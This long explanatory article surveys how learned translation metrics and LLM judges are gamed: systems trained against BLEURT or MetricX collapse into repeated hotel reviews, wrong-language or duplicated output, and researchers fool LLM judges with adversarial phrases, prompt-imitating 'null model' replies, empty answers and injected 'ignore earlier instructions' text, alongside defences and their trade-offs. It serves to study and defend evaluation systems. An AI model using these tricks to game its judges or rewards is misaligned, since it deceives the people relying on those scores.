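| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% |
| UniTE without the source | −32% | −12% | 0% | +3% |

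MRT with BLEURT as the metric raised the system's BLEURT score by 15% but lowered its BLEU score from 28.4 to practically zero. Of the 3,003 sentences in the test set, the system translated 689 as the same German hotel review and another 386 as a copy that differed only in one capital letter. The review begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" (the hotel's location was basically excellent), praises the staff, and then repeats both points.

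The review is a universal adversarial text. BLEURT gives it 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against an English sentence wishing the reader sunshine. For comparison, professional human translations averaged about 0.76 in Freitag and colleagues' English–German experiment, though on a different test set.

BARTScore rewarded simpler outputs. The most frequent German–English output, which occurred 141 times, was the exclamation "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. The next most frequent, which occurred 137 times, was a shorter version of the same output.

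Whether training collapsed depended on the metric and on the language. The table gives the change in BLEU for each direction.

| Direction | Trained on BLEURT | Trained on BARTScore | Trained on COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | −100% | −100% | −15% |
| English–Chinese | −97% | −100% | −6% |
| English–Finnish | −51% | −100% | −12% |
| German–English | −1% | −100% | −5% |
| Chinese–English | −7% | −98% | −7% |
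| Finnish–English | −4% | −8% | −3% |

When trained with BLEURT, the three systems that translate into English did not collapse, and their COMET and UniTE scores rose. The English–Finnish system got worse but collapsed less completely than the other two systems that translate out of English. Training with BARTScore failed in every direction except Finnish–English, while training with COMET never caused a collapse.

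### Why a hotel review?

Yan and colleagues attribute the collapses to unbalanced training data and to the way some metrics calculate their scores, though the evidence for these explanations is uneven.

The training data explains fairly well why the system produced hotel reviews. Its English–German corpus contains many near-identical ones, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable." A system trained on them can easily produce similar sentences, and MRT can reinforce only outputs that appear among the system's candidate translations. "Mallorca!" may come from the same kind of holiday text.

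But the winning review contains "hilfehilfsbereit", a non-word meaning roughly "helphelpful", and many stiff abbreviations that no guest would write, so it isn't just a frequent training sentence. The corpus probably provided a starting point, which training then changed to score higher. BLEURT reached its peak after 5,750 training steps, compared with 550 for COMET.

If Choshen and colleagues are right, an unlikely text should gain probability much more slowly than that. But their simulations treated each word choice separately, and a real system uses the same parameters for every source sentence. A correct translation gains probability mainly when its source sentence comes up in training, whereas a text that scores well against every reference can gain from every sentence. This may be how it overtook the correct translations.

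It is harder to explain why BLEURT scores the review so highly. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT's own training data came from the translation corpus and had the same bias. Published accounts of BLEURT's data don't support this, because the sources listed in them don't include the corpus with the hotel reviews. Pu, Chung and colleagues (*Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, 2021) trained a later generation of such metrics at Google on 479,000 rated translations from the WMT metrics competitions, and for the smaller models they added 80 million pairs made from Wikipedia sentences. Pang and colleagues also name WMT ratings as BLEURT's human data.

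The pattern across languages also counts against hotel reviews as the main cause. The German–English and English–German systems learned from the same corpus, with the reviews in both languages, yet BLEURT caused a collapse only when the output was German. It also caused one in English–Chinese, whose system learned from a different corpus. Pu and colleagues say their rating data is heavily skewed towards English. If the same is true of the BLEURT version that Yan and colleagues used, it had fewer human ratings to learn from in German and Chinese, so more texts in those languages could get arbitrary scores. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the table better than the hotel reviews do.

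The way BLEURT calculates its score doesn't explain the failure either, because BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are all networks trained to predict human ratings, and only BLEURT collapsed. The missing source text can't be the whole reason, because UniTE didn't collapse without it.

Yan and colleagues' explanation is much stronger for BARTScore. They blame its use of generation probabilities, which favour easily predicted text, and He and colleagues had already found that repetition can raise its score. When Yan and colleagues trained on the opposite direction, from hypothesis to reference, the system learned a fixed ending, or universal suffix, that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score. That fits He and colleagues' results for the same direction.

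### Keeping the system away from the review

One of Yan and colleagues' repairs mixes MRT with ordinary maximum-likelihood training:

L = λ · L_MRT + (1 − λ) · L_NLL

L_NLL is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the system assigns a low probability to the words of the human translation. If a reference has 20 words and the system assigns each a probability of 0.5, the loss is −20 · ln 0.5, or about 14. A system that produces hotel reviews regardless of the source might assign each word a probability of 0.01, for a loss of about 92. For BLEURT in English–German, λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6 worked best. With these values, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable while the learned metrics rose.

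Stopping training before the collapse also partly worked. By then, MRT on BLEURT alone had raised BLEURT, COMET and UniTE scores by more than the mixed training did, but BLEU and BERTScore had already begun to fall.

The other repair is to train on two metrics at once. A hotel review that gets a high BLEURT score gets a very low BERTScore, so the pair doesn't reward it. Pairing BLEURT with COMET also prevented the collapse and raised both COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%.

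To check that the repeated sentences had gone, Yan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the outputs,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of test sentences that got output i. The system trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58, as if it had only about 96 different outputs and used them equally often. Both pairs of metrics reached 11.55, the same as the human translations. That is also the maximum, since log₂ 3003 = 11.55, so practically every output was different.

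Entropy is a crude check, though, because it counts two outputs as different even if they differ by only one capital letter, as the two most frequent hotel reviews do. A system that varied the review slightly for each source would also reach an entropy of 11.55. The scores from other metrics are better evidence that the repair worked, especially when BLEURT is paired with BERTScore, because COMET and UniTE improved without being part of the reward. When COMET is in the pair, its improvement proves little, and UniTE's is weaker evidence because the two metrics are closely related.

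Neither repair changes BLEURT. A developer who uses them gets a better translation system, but anyone who submits the hotel review to BLEURT will still get a high score. Pang and colleagues consider changing the scorer by having people rate the system's latest outputs, retraining the reward on those ratings, and repeating the cycle. A single round would expose the hotel review, since no annotator would accept it as a translation of a thousand different sentences. This approach is expensive because translations need bilingual raters and the system may learn to exploit a new flaw after each round.

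Keeping the system close to the original model is easier but less reliable. In Pang and colleagues' BLEURT experiment, long translations became repetitive even with a large β. The original model can also give degenerate texts a high probability, and then staying close to it offers little protection. Developers also need a separate measure of quality to choose β, since they can't detect the reward's errors from the reward alone.

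Yan and colleagues also had difficulty finding the flaws. They recognised a collapse by the fall in the other metrics, and they warn that a defect common to all the metrics would have stayed hidden. This matters most for COMET. Training on it lowered BLEU in every translation direction but raised UniTE. The translations could have been good but worded differently from the references, or COMET and UniTE could share a weakness through their common encoder. The search was also narrow, with only 12 candidates per sentence, and researchers later found a hub text for COMET, a single text that it rates highly for many unrelated inputs.

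## 2024–2025: The first attacks on LLM judges

A metric like COMET needs human ratings, which nobody has collected for most of what people ask a chatbot to write. A developer can use an LLM judge without such ratings, and can use the same judge for summaries, conversations and exam answers.

Speed was another reason to use LLM judges. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a new model waits weeks or even months for enough votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Benchmarks that use an LLM judge instead of voters are cheap and rank models much as the voters do. Ranking high on one of them is good publicity, which gives developers a reason to cheat.

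### Four words that raise the grade

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a short phrase that would raise a judge's grade for any text that ended with it. They used the same kind of word-by-word search as the 2020 attack on spoken-language graders. Because an attacker usually can't experiment on the real judge, the researchers learned the phrases on a substitute, the 3-billion-parameter model FlanT5-xl, and then tried them on other judges.

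They used two collections of machine-written texts that people had already rated. SummEval has 100 passages with 16 summaries each, and TopicalChat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. They learned the phrases on a fifth of each collection and tested them on the rest.

In absolute scoring, a text's score is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each:

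s = Σₖ k · P(k), with k from 1 to 5

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.4 to grade 3 and 0.6 to grade 4, the text scores 3.6. In pairwise comparison, the judge compared each pair in both orders. With F(i, j) as the probability that it prefers the first text when i comes before j, text i beats text j with probability

p_ij = ½ · [F(i, j) + 1 − F(j, i)]

Before an attack, this averages exactly 50% over all pairs. The table gives the results on FlanT5 itself. Raina, Liusie and Gales learned separate phrases for the two modes and for each criterion.

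| Criterion | Grade, no phrase | Grade, four words | Chance of winning, no phrase | Chance of winning, four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 | 4.74 | 50% | 51.3% |
| Summaries, factual consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 | 50% | 57.1% |
| Replies, overall quality | 2.93 | 4.63 | 50% | 53.9% |

With absolute scoring, the four words moved a summary from the middle of the 16 to first place almost every time, with an average rank of 1.03. The change in rank overstates the effect, because the 16 summarisation systems had average scores between 3.61 and 3.79, and a much smaller rise would have put a summary ahead of most of the others.

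FlanT5 was also a poor judge of summaries in this mode. Its overall grades had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with human ratings, compared with 0.55 in pairwise comparison, and a less accurate judge may be easier to manipulate. But for replies the two correlations were close, at 0.36 and 0.39, and the phrase still raised the grade far more than the chance of winning. The two modes therefore probably do differ in robustness.

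The phrases transferred unevenly to other judges. The next table gives average grades for overall quality.

| Judge | Summaries, no phrase | Summaries, four words | Replies, no phrase | Replies, four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3.74 | 4.44 | 2.32 | 3.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.57 | 2.36 |

Only Llama-2 gave clearly higher grades, though a three-word version of the phrase raised GPT-3.5's average for replies to 3.61. Raina, Liusie and Gales suspect that longer phrases fit the peculiarities of the substitute model too closely. The phrases transferred better on a narrower criterion. When Mistral graded how well a reply continues the conversation, four words raised the average from 2.01 to 3.27.

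According to the paper's introduction, the phrases make Llama-2, Mistral and ChatGPT return the maximum score whatever the text, but no average for Llama-2 or Mistral in the paper's tables reaches 4.5 out of 5. GPT-3.5's scores for continuity are close to the maximum, but they are identical to FlanT5's, so a copying error seems likely.

Failed transfer doesn't make a judge safe, though. A phrase learned directly on Llama-2 worked at least as well as the transferred one.

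### Why pairwise comparison resisted

Raina, Liusie and Gales first suggest that a comparison is harder to attack because the phrase has to work against every text that the judge might compare with the attacked one. In absolute scoring, the phrase only has to push the text into some region that the judge handles poorly and happens to overrate.

Their other explanation is that the phrase has to work in both orders. The judge answers "A" for the first text and "B" for the second, so the phrase must make "A" more likely when the attacked text comes first and less likely when it comes second. To test this, they learned new phrases for one position only. With the attacked summary always first, the best phrase raised the summary's chance of winning from 41.5% to 50.0%. With the summary always second, the chance rose from 58.5% to 62.6%. These gains are not much larger than those with both orders,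 so Raina, Liusie and Gales concluded that something else probably contributes a good deal to the robustness. They did not test the first explanation.

They still recommended pairwise comparison as an effective defence, despite its cost. Later that year, a different kind of attack got past it.

### One answer to 805 questions

Zheng, Pang and colleagues entered "null models", which always output the same text whatever the question, in three popular benchmarks. All three used the November 2023 preview version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with answers from a version of GPT-4. Arena-Hard-Auto works similarly with 500 questions, while in MT-Bench the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10.

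Plain persuasion failed. Replies that praised themselves or told the judge to choose them won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval.

The reply that succeeded imitates the layout of the judge's prompt. It contains a made-up question and made-up answers, which the judge compares instead of the real ones. Zheng, Pang and colleagues designed the reply to win in either position, so swapping the order of the two replies gives no protection. They then improved it by adding a prefix optimised on questions from a different, public collection, so a cheat wouldn't need to know the benchmark's questions.

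| Benchmark | Imitation only | With optimised prefix | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, grade out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. AlpacaEval's developers introduced it to make cheating harder, but the null model's reply is short, so the correction raised the model's win rate by almost ten points.

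These results are compatible with the resistance that Raina, Liusie and Gales found. Their attack phrases were strings of ordinary words, which left the comparison between the two texts intact. The null model's reply replaces that comparison and misleads the judge about which two texts it is comparing, so comparing them doesn't help.

With Llama-3 as the judge, the imitation alone won under 3% of comparisons, but the imitation with the prefix won about 95% after length control. Zheng, Pang and colleagues think the Llama models are harder to mislead with the imitation alone because they follow instructions less well than GPT-4. That may be true, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama agreed with human preferences about as often as GPT-4 did (68.8% and 69.2%), so it wasn't simply a worse judge.

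Zheng, Pang and colleagues call their attack a proof of concept, and anyone who read a few of the submitted answers would notice the trick. But benchmarks of this kind are designed so that nobody has to read the answers, so the attack could go unnoticed.

Other attacks also put instructions in the answer, which security researchers call prompt injection. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) credits JudgeDeceiver with the first prompt injection optimised by a program against a judge. It also describes the Emoji Attack, which targets judges that check answers for harmful content. The model being tested scatters emojis through its answer. The emojis split words into unfamiliar tokens, and those with positive associations also make the judge more likely to call the answer harmless.

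### Correct answers with nothing in them

A judge with a reference answer should be harder to fool, at least on questions with one right answer. Developers rely on this when they train models to reason. The judge receives a question, the model's answer and the correct answer, and outputs "yes" or "no". The model gets a reward for a "yes".

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem by accident when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, made up of phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, but the judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, kept accepting them.

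Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such replies on a range of judges. The replies were brief openings of this kind, single punctuation marks, and a blank space. The questions came from five datasets, three of them mathematical. The table shows the share of these empty replies that each judge accepted as correct, on average and for the worst combination of reply and dataset. Kappa measures each judge's agreement with human verdicts on ordinary answers.

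| Judge | Accepted, average | Accepted, worst case | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, with empty openings added to the training data | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

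Claude 4 did worst on the blank space, which it accepted for 57.7% of the questions in MATH, a collection of school competition problems. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers did little to predict how often it would accept empty replies. Qwen2.5 72B had a kappa of 0.88, almost as high as GPT-4o's, but accepted more than four times as many empty replies.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges weren't safer. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with few mistakes of this kind, while the 32B and 72B models wrongly accepted more answers. The smallest model, at 0.5B, wrongly accepted the fewest, but its verdicts showed little agreement with other judgments.

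When Zhao and colleagues had the judge reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, the average for Qwen2.5 72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the average for the 7B model rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better. On GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, the share that Qwen2.5 72B accepted fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the large model solves the problem itself, finds that its solution matches the reference and accepts the reply without checking it. This would also explain why being better at mathematics doesn't help, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Results were mixed on the two non-mathematical collections, where the share fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. Zhao and colleagues also caution that a judge often needs the question to assess these more general answers.

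### How far retraining repaired the judge

The last row of the table shows the results of Zhao and colleagues' fix. They took 20,000 questions from an existing training set for judges, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step answer to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the task. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, added them to the 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on the combined set. None of the ten test replies appeared in the new examples, and accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed.

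Most of the improvement over the original 7B model, though, came from fine-tuning on the 160,000 ordinary examples, which lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The additional 20,000 lowered it to 0.1%.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, gave the repaired judge a harder test. They wrote a program to find short, natural-looking replies that turn a judge's "no" into a "yes", and ran it on six general-purpose models, including Qwen3 30B and Llama-3.3 70B. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, the judge wrongly accepted at least one reply from a large pool on more than 90% of questions. The pool for Llama-3.3 on MATH had 936 replies. A typical single reply succeeded about 30% of the time.

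The pool succeeded for 9.6% of MATH questions on the repaired judge and 10.8% on the judge without the 20,000 extra examples. The two rates were just as close on the other three collections, so the extra examples added almost nothing to ordinary fine-tuning against unfamiliar replies. Li, Wu and Liu also didn't search for replies that work on the repaired judge in particular, so 9.6% is more of a lower limit.

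All these figures are for attacks in which the string replaces the whole answer. When Li, Wu and Liu appended the same strings to a real but wrong solution, the average success rate was at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma models, 27.5% on a small Llama and zero on both fine-tuned judges. It was still 58.1% on Omni-Judge, a specialised judge. A student or developer who used these strings to get credit for plausible wrong work would therefore fool most of these judges much less often than someone who submitted only the string.

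A model in training can stop giving solutions altogether, as Zhao and colleagues' model did. Li, Wu and Liu did ten training runs on each of two collections with Qwen3 30B as the judge, and in eight of the 20 runs the model collapsed into giving answers that the judge wrongly rewarded. After they fine-tuned the judge on the replies their program had found, none of another 20 runs collapsed.

### Fifteen attacks and newer judges

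*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest comparison, a test suite called RobustJudge. It covers 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 judges, and a revised version includes two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B. For each task, the researchers had a weak model write a bad answer, checked by hand that it was bad, and then used each attack to alter it.

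In pairwise comparison, an attack succeeds if the judge fails to prefer the reference answer. In absolute scoring, it succeeds if this quantity is above zero:

0.1 × (change in grade) − (change in quality)

Grades run from 1 to 10. For translations and summaries, the quality measure is BLEURT, and subtracting its change from the change in grade is meant to remove any real improvement in the text. This criterion is very weak, because an attack can meet it without raising the grade. If the added text leaves the grade at 4 but lowers BLEURT from 0.50 to 0.45, the result is 0 − (−0.05) = 0.05, and the attack counts as a success.

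The strongest attack combined several kinds of injected instruction. On translations it succeeded in 94.6% of cases with absolute scoring and 51.1% with pairwise comparison, averaged over four judges. Raina, Liusie and Gales also found absolute scoring more vulnerable, but the two figures here are hardly comparable. A pairwise attack counts as a success only if the judge chooses wrongly, and the successes include any comparisons the judge would have got wrong without an attack. Phrases from a vocabulary search like theirs did badly here, lowering the average score from each of the four judges after the adjustment for quality.

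Failure rates varied widely by task and by judge model. Averaged over three attacks, judges failed in 69.6% of pairwise comparisons for news summaries, 35.3% for translations, and about 30% for mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. In mathematics, the rate ranged from 6.8% with Qwen2.5 7B to 60.0% with Mistral 7B.

The wording of the judge's prompt mattered just as much. Under one attack, Mistral 7B failed in 37.5% of comparisons with one widely used prompt and 96.3% with another. Li, Xu and colleagues assembled a new prompt from parts of existing ones. Among other things, it tells the judge to write its own translation before it compares the two. With this prompt, Mistral failed in 14.2% of comparisons under the same attack.

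Newer models weren't consistently better at resisting the attacks. Attacks counted as successful in 82.8% of cases on GPT-5 and 92.1% on gpt-oss-120B, compared with 71.3% on GPT-4o. Because the bar for success was low, the size of the effect is more informative. The average adjusted rise in score was 0.12 on GPT-5, or a little over one grade out of ten, and 0.26 on gpt-oss-120B. One attack, which tells the judge to ignore its earlier instructions, produced a rise of 0.86 on gpt-oss-120B, nearly the whole scale. Both models date from August 2025, so these results don't show how the judges of late 2026 would do.

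Li, Xu and colleagues also tested a commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud service. Standard attacks barely changed its grades. They then used the judge's feedback to rewrite a flawed answer and padded it with irrelevant text. The answer's overall grade varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10, depending on the length of the padding. They tried this on only one answer, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

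### Perplexity filters and other defences

The simplest defence is to reject answers with high perplexity, since a language model assigns low probability to strings of odd words. Raina, Liusie and Gales tested this using Mistral 7B to compute perplexity and called it fairly effective, with F1 scores from about 0.70 to 0.82 depending on the phrase.

That seems too generous, because half of their test texts contained an attack. A detector that flags every text would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. For the two-word phrase that raises the overall grade of summaries, the reported precision of 0.539 and recall of 0.988 mean the detector flagged about 85% of the summaries that contained no attack.

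Even the detector with the best result would be hard to use. Its precision was 0.785 and its recall was 0.851, so it flagged about 23% of replies without the phrase. If 10 of 1,000 replies contained the phrase, it would catch eight or nine of them and wrongly flag about 230 others.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues set their filter to accept every honest answer from GPT-4. It also accepted the imitation of the judge's prompt, which is mostly normal English. Rewording the judge's prompt and keeping the real version secret didn't help either. With Llama-3 8B as the judge, a reply optimised on four reworded versions still reached a length-controlled win rate of 92.1% on the original prompt.

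The table gives Li, Xu and colleagues' results for all eight defences on translations. About 60% of attacks succeeded without a defence. For the three defences that reject suspicious answers, the last column is the share of honest answers they accept. For the other five, it measures how well honest answers keep their usual grades.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Honest answers accepted, or grades preserved |
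|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Perplexity filter on short passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Second language model that looks for attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Breaking words into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Delimiters around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Instructions repeated after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Extra warning in the prompt | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Reserved markers that separate instructions from the answer | 59.8% | 84.1% |

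Some defences don't affect genuine answers but stop few attacks or none. Those that stop many attacks also spoil a large share of genuine evaluations. A second language model is the best compromise, but it still rejects a third of genuine translations and requires an extra call for every answer.

An attacker who knows about the defence would probably do better than the table shows. Li, Xu and colleagues left such attackers to future work. Raina, Liusie and Gales acknowledged that an adaptive attack might evade a perplexity check, as one did with the spoken-language grader in 2020.

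## 2023–2026: Metrics as training rewards, and one text that COMET rates highly everywhere

While some researchers attacked LLM judges, developers of translation metrics tried to repair their own systems. The obvious method is to write bad translations on purpose, label them with low scores and add them to the training data. BLEURT's developers had already done this with random sentence pairs. *MetricX-23* (Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues at Google, 2023) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such examples.

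MetricX, like BLEURT, processes the hypothesis and the reference together in one network. The network is mT5, a multilingual language model from Google, and the QE version of the metric uses the source in place of the reference. In a simple test, Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues scored a reference translation against itself and a machine translation against the same reference. After training on DA ratings, MetricX scored the reference higher than the machine translation in only 31% of cases. Unlike COMET, MetricX isn't given the difference between the two texts explicitly, so it has to learn from examples that identical texts deserve a perfect score, and the human ratings probably include few such examples.

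The team made two sets of synthetic examples from about 180,000 reference translations. In one set, the hypothesis was a copy of the reference and was labelled with the highest possible score. In the other, the hypothesis was empty and was labelled with the lowest. Adding a small share of these to the DA ratings, at most 2%, raised the result of the check from 31% to almost 100%. But the metric's agreement with human ratings of individual translations fell as they added more synthetic examples. With the smaller set of MQM ratings, adding about 2,000 synthetic examples raised the result from between 80% and 90% to nearly 99% and slightly improved agreement with human ratings.

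MetricX learns from DA ratings first and MQM ratings second, so the team also tested where the synthetic examples should go.

| Synthetic examples added to | Exact copy scores above the machine translation |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 46.2% |
| DA stage only | 82.0% |
| MQM stage only | 91.9% |
| Both stages | 97.5% |

The version they entered in the 2023 WMT competition used the examples only in the second stage, because they didn't try using them in both stages until after the deadline. Agreement with human ratings of individual translations was almost the same in all four cases.

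The check covers only exact copies, the easy case. A metric can learn to score an empty line low without learning to penalize other bad texts. Google therefore widened the range of bad texts used in training. According to its description on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the released MetricX-23 models were trained on more varied synthetic data than the competition entry, to handle problems such as over-translation (adding content that the source doesn't have). For MetricX-24, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) added synthetic examples to both training stages to target several common failures, including under-translation and fluent translations unrelated to the source.

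MetricX-24 is also a hybrid, a single network that can score a translation given the source, the reference or both. It was among the metrics that agreed best with human ratings in the 2024 competition, which made it attractive as a training reward.

### A whisky label and a simple rule

A reward that needs no reference lets a developer train a translation system on any text in the source language, without paying for human translations. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, tried this with three QE metrics, two of them from the COMET family and one from the UniTE family. Their training method, RAFT, works in rounds:

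1. Sample eight translations of each sentence from the current system.
2. Score them with the QE metric and keep the best one.
3. Fine-tune the system on the translations kept, then start again.

The reward rose throughout training, but quality often rose and then fell, or fell from the start. This is *over-optimisation*, where a higher reward no longer means better output. It occurred in three of four settings when one of the COMET metrics was the reward.

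In one Chinese–English example, the metric gave the correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", a reward of 2.84. A version that added five invented rules, beginning with "Always drink responsibly", got 5.60. A German translation got 4.58, although the target language was English.

Errors like these were rare early in training and could surge late, because training on the highest-scoring samples makes them more common each round. Suppose 1% of a system's samples are bad translations that the metric always scores above correct ones, and each new training example is the highest-scoring of eight samples. The chance that at least one of the eight is bad is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, so 8% of the new training examples are bad. If the system then produced such texts 8% of the time, the next round would raise the share to 47%, and the one after that to 99%. Real fine-tuning changes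 a system less in one round, but the growth follows the same pattern.

He, Wang and colleagues sorted the most common errors into two groups, wrong length and wrong language, and wrote a rule against both:

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) − P if |y|/|x| lies outside [L, U] or y is in the wrong language, and r(x, y) otherwise

Here |y|/|x| is the length of the translation divided by the length of the source, and L and U are the lowest and highest plausible values of that ratio. They made the penalty P infinite, which excludes any translation outside this range from selection.

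The table shows the results for NLLB, a translation model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters, on language pairs with little training data. Each cell gives the score before RAFT, after RAFT without the rule, and after RAFT with it.

| Direction | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 83.1 / 85.2 / 84.5 | 70.2 / 72.5 / 71.3 |
| Ukrainian–English | 71.1 / 64.7 / 77.7 | 62.7 / 33.2 / 67.0 |
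| Ukrainian–Czech | 73.2 / 70.5 / 83.1 | 61.5 / 29.7 / 70.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 57.3 / 73.8 / 72.0 | 43.4 / 30.1 / 55.1 |
| Average | 71.2 / 73.6 / 79.3 | 59.4 / 41.4 / 65.9 |

Without the rule, average BLEURT fell by 18 points while average COMET rose by 2.4. When the researchers read the outputs, they found many in the wrong language. The clearest case was Czech–Ukrainian, where COMET rose by 16.5 points and BLEURT fell by 13.3. These COMET scores came from the ordinary version, which had a Ukrainian reference for each sentence. The increase in COMET is consistent with the small deductions that Zouhar and colleagues measured for text in the wrong language.

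The rule turned an average loss into a gain, and people who compared the translations also preferred those produced after training with it. But Llama-2, a language model from Meta, improved about equally with and without the rule on the same language pairs (its average BLEURT score rose from 58.6 to 69.5 and 69.6). He, Wang and colleagues suspect that the language pair, the reward and the starting model all matter. A developer who doesn't know in advance whether training will collapse may as well use the rule, since it adds very little overhead.

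An invented sentence of plausible length in the right language still passes both tests, and language identification programs are unreliable for languages with very little written text.

### Korean for Chinese

Liu and colleagues had the same trouble in 2026 with much stronger metrics. They wanted language models to translate better among about 100 languages. Most of these languages have few human translations to learn from, so the team used MetricX-24 as the reward, without reference translations.

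They trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several translations of each sentence, here eight. What counts is how a translation's reward compares with the others in its group:

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Training makes translations with a positive A more probable. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between scores, so a small error in the metric can affect training as much as a large one. If seven correct translations all get −2.0 and a bad one gets −1.9, the bad one's A is about 2.6. It would also be about 2.6 if the seven had got −12. With minimum risk training, a small error in the metric takes longer to do damage.

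The table shows how MetricX-24 scored four faulty outputs for an English sentence about keeping gymnastics safe, which the model was supposed to translate into Chinese. The scale runs from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect.

| Output | MetricX-24 score |
|---|---|
| A Korean translation | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry | −2.05 |
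| A Chinese translation written out twice | −2.91 |

The scale follows MQM, so MetricX's penalty for writing Korean instead of Chinese was about the same as for two minor errors. XCOMET gave the Korean text 97.90 out of 100. Liu and colleagues don't list the score of a correct translation, so these examples alone don't prove that a faulty output could score higher than a correct one. Their training runs are better evidence of that.

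When MetricX was the only reward, models increasingly repeated the source sentence, and the metric gave these copies a perfect score. Tests by He, Zhang and colleagues in 2022 had shown the same weakness in the QE version of COMET.

A small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, learned to write its translation, then a label announcing a Chinese translation, then the same translation again. It ended up doing this in 100% of cases, while the larger models never did. MetricX-24 receives its texts joined into one sequence, with any reference after the hypothesis, and Liu and colleagues think it treated the second copy as a reference that the hypothesis matched perfectly. The metric's hybrid design, which accepts input with or without a reference, is a plausible cause, since a metric that never received references couldn't make this error.

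### Checking the language and matching the words

To repair the reward, Liu and colleagues combined MetricX with two simpler checks:

r = −25 if the translation is in the wrong language, and otherwise r = MetricX + 20 · F

F measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. A multilingual embedding model produces a vector for each word, and a program links a source word to a translated word if each is similar enough to the other. Precision is the number of links divided by the number of words in the translation, and recall is that number divided by the number of words in the source. F combines the two as BERTScore does.

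In a hypothetical example, a source and its translation have ten words each, with nine links. Precision and recall are both 0.9, so F is 0.9 and adds 18 points. If the model adds ten words that correspond to nothing in the source, precision falls to 0.45 and F to 0.6, which adds only 12 points. This six-point drop is far more than MetricX deducts for the extra words. Leaving out half the translation would similarly lower recall.

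Word matching creates a new incentive to copy words from the source, because a copied word matches itself perfectly. An ordinary language check often passed the resulting mixed-language sentences. The researchers therefore used a second program to remove the foreign words, then ran the language check and the word matching on what was left.

The next table shows how each part of the reward affected LLaMAX, a multilingual language model with 8 billion parameters. The scores are for translations from seven languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits text into pieces in the same way for every language. The XCOMET figures cover only the languages that XCOMET supports, and any translation in the wrong language gets the lowest possible XCOMET score.

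| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human reference translations | 0% | 62 | – | – |

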